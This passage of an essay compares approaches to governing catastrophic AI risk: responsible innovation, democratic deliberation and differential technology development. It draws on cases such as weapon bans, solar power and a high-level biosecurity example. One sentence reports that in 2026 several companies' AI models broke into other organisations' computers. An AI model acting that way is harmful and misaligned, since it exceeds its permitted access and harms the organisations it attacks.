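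Its main argument is that responsible innovation requires time to think, openness and a willingness to deliberate together. In the scenario, AI systems improve themselves from month to month, companies and governments hide their breakthroughs, and countries measure success by national power, so ethics boards, public consultation and voluntary principles cannot keep up. It also cites events that had already happened. Technology companies had cut their ethics teams, and in 2023 they largely ignored an open letter in which more than 1,000 experts asked for a pause in the largest training runs.

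The conclusion, which is milder than the argument, is that responsible innovation is "insufficient alone" but not obsolete. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative lists measures that might fill the gap, including treaties that cap computing power, an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, automatic shutdown systems for models, whistleblower protection, and emergency moratoria.

Nearly all of these measures enforce a limit, but somebody would still have to decide where to set it and what it is meant to protect. Inspectors can count computer chips without knowing whether citizens want a slower route to superintelligence or no superintelligence at all. The measures would therefore give responsible innovation the enforcement it lacks, but leave open many of the questions its scholars want people to discuss.

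The test is also a little unfair. It mostly examines what consultation could achieve once a race is under way, but supporters of anticipatory governance want people to prepare before then. A panel could discuss now what should happen if AI systems begin to improve themselves. The 2008 forum showed that sittings can be short compared with the years companies spend raising money and building data centres for frontier models. The ASU report accepts that *AI 2027* is an exercise in anticipation, because it described a possible race early enough for people to respond.

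Responsiveness is the weaker point. A panel's advice would have to become binding before the race began, but neither framework gives anyone the power to make it binding. The pauses of 2026 showed that a fast-moving industry can stop, but it was the companies' own leaders who decided to pause.

### Removing a danger at its source

Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it. Asking why anyone wants a system can reveal unnecessary hazards. A company that wants to find new drugs faster could build an agent that plans experiments, writes its own software and orders materials, and then spend years learning to control it. If the company asks what it needs, it may find that it only needs a program that predicts how molecules will behave. An evaluator who first sees the project after the agent is built is much less likely to suggest this.

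Jack Stilgoe, lead author on the 2013 framework, thinks that discussions of superintelligence rarely take this path. In the Future of Life Institute's 2017 podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, he observed that scientists who gather to assess a risk tend to frame it in ways that lead to technical solutions. He said the proposed answer to superintelligence was normally "more AI not less AI", supplied by engineers with little role for politicians. He was more hopeful about the campaign against autonomous weapons, because the campaigners sought action from the people who control armed forces.

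Stilgoe returned to the subject in a 2024 *Science* essay, "Technological risks are not the end of the world", arguing that the debate about existential risk leaves too little room for technology's ordinary harms. One reply is that people can work on both, and that they may learn about future failures from present ones. Present and speculative dangers have also been harder to separate since 2026, when several companies' models broke into other organisations' computers. Stilgoe's point about framing is harder to answer, because a company may sincerely fear extinction and still define the problem as one for its own engineers to solve.

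Maynard described himself on the podcast as something of a cynic about projections of superintelligence. He thought it made no sense to spend millions on a hypothetical threat while neglecting problems such as algorithmic bias. But he also wanted people to steer a technology early so that the long-term dangers would be less likely. He had met technologists who were very worried about where AI was going, believed they could solve the problems without telling anyone, and feared that an informed public would get in the way of their research. Maynard thought they overestimated the reaction, since most people hear about a new technology and get on with their lives. He added that researchers who do meet opposition are better off meeting it early.

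Governments have occasionally ruled out a purpose before anyone used a weapon for it. In 1995 the United Nations issued a protocol against laser weapons intended to blind people, which came into force in 1998. The Red Cross, quoted by Sandberg, called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. The protocol has gaps, as armies have since developed lasers that dazzle soldiers or blind equipment, but states have largely supported it.

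Sandberg compares many such cases, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and finds that bans tend to work under these conditions:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want it.
- A single authority makes the decision and enforces it.

Blinding lasers met the condition of low demand. Frontier AI meets the infrastructure condition, because data centres are hard to hide, but many companies and states want the technology and no single authority controls it. A decision about the technology's purpose can therefore remove a hazard from one company's plans much more easily than it can prevent others from creating that hazard.

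The same reasoning applies to lock-in, which supporters of both frameworks hoped to prevent. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the dilemma of control is more severe for some issues than for others. Catastrophic risk from AI looks like a severe case. Engineers learn most about a dangerous system by building it, and by then they may be unable to withdraw it. People could also lose control slowly, without any accident, if hospitals, armies and ministries came to depend on systems that only a couple of companies could run. Lock-in is a shared subject for scholars of responsible innovation and people concerned about extinction. Brundage told Beckstead that the scholars were sometimes interested in the long-term effects of technology on justice, though hardly at all in extinction.

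### Who may choose the risks?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, apply the question of purpose to the study of catastrophe and argue that the field's founders built their own hopes into its central definition. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to destroy its potential for desirable development. They say this potential has in practice meant a highly advanced civilisation, perhaps spread through space and full of enhanced or digital people. On that view, which few people are likely to share, a future in which people lived sustainably and equally for a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as a nuclear war that killed everyone would be.

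Cremer and Kemp think this definition affects policy. If the goal is a high-tech future, stopping a dangerous technology also looks like a disaster, so writers recommend research on building advanced AI safely instead of a delay, a moratorium or a survey of what citizens want. These writers also tend to assume that competition makes powerful technologies inevitable. Cremer and Kemp reply that if the world cannot avoid building dangerous technologies, the lock-in these writers fear has already happened.

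Cremer and Kemp want scholars to separate the question of how likely extinction is, which scientists can study, from the question of which futures are worth having, which everyone may judge. They would also put proposed policies before deliberative assemblies and then ask a wider group of citizens to approve them. They argue that the people who will bear a risk are entitled to choose it, and that diverse groups can solve problems more accurately than groups of similar experts. For the second claim, they cite mathematical models and experiments with citizens' assemblies. They add that democracy restrains extreme measures, because ordinary citizens would hardly sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of colonising the galaxy.

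Some of Cremer and Kemp's own examples count against their argument about restraint. They describe how the United States, a democracy, passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and how it gave the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. They can reply that fear pushed deliberation aside in these cases, which is why they want assemblies. But an AI crisis would create the same pressure to skip the assembly.

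The argument that diversity improves accuracy is strongest when people can find out whether they were right. A diverse group working on a practical problem can test its ideas and drop the bad ones. It can't test predictions about extinction this way, so diversity may help the group consider more dangers without helping it identify which are real.

Someone who cares mainly about future generations could also object that an assembly represents only the living. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject risks that could kill a large part of the electorate. That is plausible for a pandemic in the next decade, but much less so for harm to people a century from now. The assemblies they imagine would include citizens from around the world, but nothing would oblige a company or a superpower to obey them.

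Many experts complain that the public is too cautious, for example about genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Cremer and Kemp count this caution in favour of their proposal. Caution is an advantage when rejecting a dangerous technology does little harm, but a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. Cremer and Kemp recognise that attempts to reduce one risk can increase another, and citizens' assemblies would have to guard against that as carefully as governments do.

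They concede that a view is not wrong merely because few people hold it. They base their case for democracy on uncertainty. If philosophers cannot agree on what makes a future good, a small group with one answer should not choose which risks everyone else takes.

### Changing the order of inventions

Cremer and Kemp prefer bans and moratoria to differential technology development, Bostrom's proposal to change the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it.

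In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues presented the idea as "a responsible innovation principle". They argued that responsible innovation had mostly dealt with technologies one at a time, and that governments and funders should also consider how technologies affect one another. In the 2023 revision, they more modestly called it a consideration for governing innovation and said that it was no substitute for broader responsible innovation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the idea and dropped the label "responsible innovation principle" from its title and abstract.

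Three types of technology can reduce the risk from another one:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology. American engineers added coded locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, for instance. According to Sandberg, the armed forces resented the locks and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm while leaving the basic technology as it was, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
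- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less danger. Solar panels can replace coal.

Solar power also shows that people can speed up a technology on purpose. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about a ninth of its original level. Governments and companies kept investing while the panels were too expensive to compete, and the investment eventually paid off.

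To see how the approach would work for AI, suppose a company plans to release a general-purpose model that is good enough at biology to help design a new virus:

1. Name the danger. Somebody with modest training could ask the model for a design and order the DNA from a firm that makes it on request.
2. List the technologies that would reduce it. Filters on the model are a safety technology. Better screening of DNA orders and faster vaccine production are defensive. A narrow program that designs vaccines, trained without data on the most dangerous viruses, could be a substitute.
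3. Check that each one really helps. Screening acts directly on the danger, so its effect is fairly easy to judge. Some vaccine research is less clear-cut, because it may involve making a virus more dangerous in order to study it.
4. Change the timing. Funders pay for screening and vaccines now. The company holds back the model's biological abilities until the DNA firms can recognise a harmful sequence that is on no list of known viruses.
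5. Keep watching. Laboratories are acquiring machines that make DNA on a desktop, and these would need safeguards of their own.

The dynamic behind the unilateralist's curse helps protective technologies, since one willing funder is enough. If 20 funders decided independently and each had only a 10% chance of funding better screening, the chance that at least one would fund it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Holding back the model is much harder, because every company with a similar model would have to hold theirs back too.

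The exercise answers some of the 2013 questions about purpose better than others:

| Purpose question | What the exercise answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Why are they doing this? | The screening and the vaccines reduce a named danger | Why the company wants a general model with these abilities |
| Are the motives open, and in the public interest? | Funders can state their reason for paying for protection | Whether the company's reasons are commercial, scientific or competitive |
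| Who will benefit, and what will they gain? | Everybody whom an engineered pandemic would threaten | Who profits from the model, and who could afford the vaccines |
| What are the alternatives? | Safer tools for the same job, or the same tools in a different order | Spending the money on something else, such as clinics |

Sandbrink and colleagues allow for halting a technology under this approach, but only because of its risk. If the screening and vaccines arrived in time, someone using the approach would have no further reason to object to the model, though a citizen might still object that nobody had asked for it.

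Sandberg's own example for AI is alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Because AI is so desirable, he thinks making it safe is more plausible than giving it up, and he wants progress on safety to stay ahead of progress on capability. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, objects that much alignment research also speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities, for instance because a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product and attracts more investment. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could help people make terrible weapons. Amodei also argues that researchers could have learned little from the weaker models of 2023. If he is right, some safety work cannot be done in advance, because it depends on studying the dangerous technology itself.

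Sandberg accepts that differential development works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to foresee and usually mixed. It is therefore poorly suited to AI as a whole. It looks more promising for a single danger, such as the DNA order in the example.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably predict, years ahead, which of several technologies that do not yet exist will be safest. They also ask why finely adjusting the speed of many connected technologies across the world should be easier than banning a few. Sandberg can reply that governments find it easier to fund new research than to cut off old research, and that every ban he examined leaked to some extent. This defends only the protective half of the approach, because delaying a technology that companies and states badly want faces most of the same obstacles as banning it.

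In the 1970s governments agreed to a convention against using weather modification as a weapon, after American forces had tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War. Cremer and Kemp cite it as evidence that states can give up a military technology. Sandberg includes it among the more successful bans, but points out that the technology was limited and unreliable, so states gave up little. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI because governments wanted them badly. Controls slowed their spread largely because the raw materials and key components were hard to obtain. Similar controls on AI would depend on frontier models continuing to need scarce chips and very large data centres.
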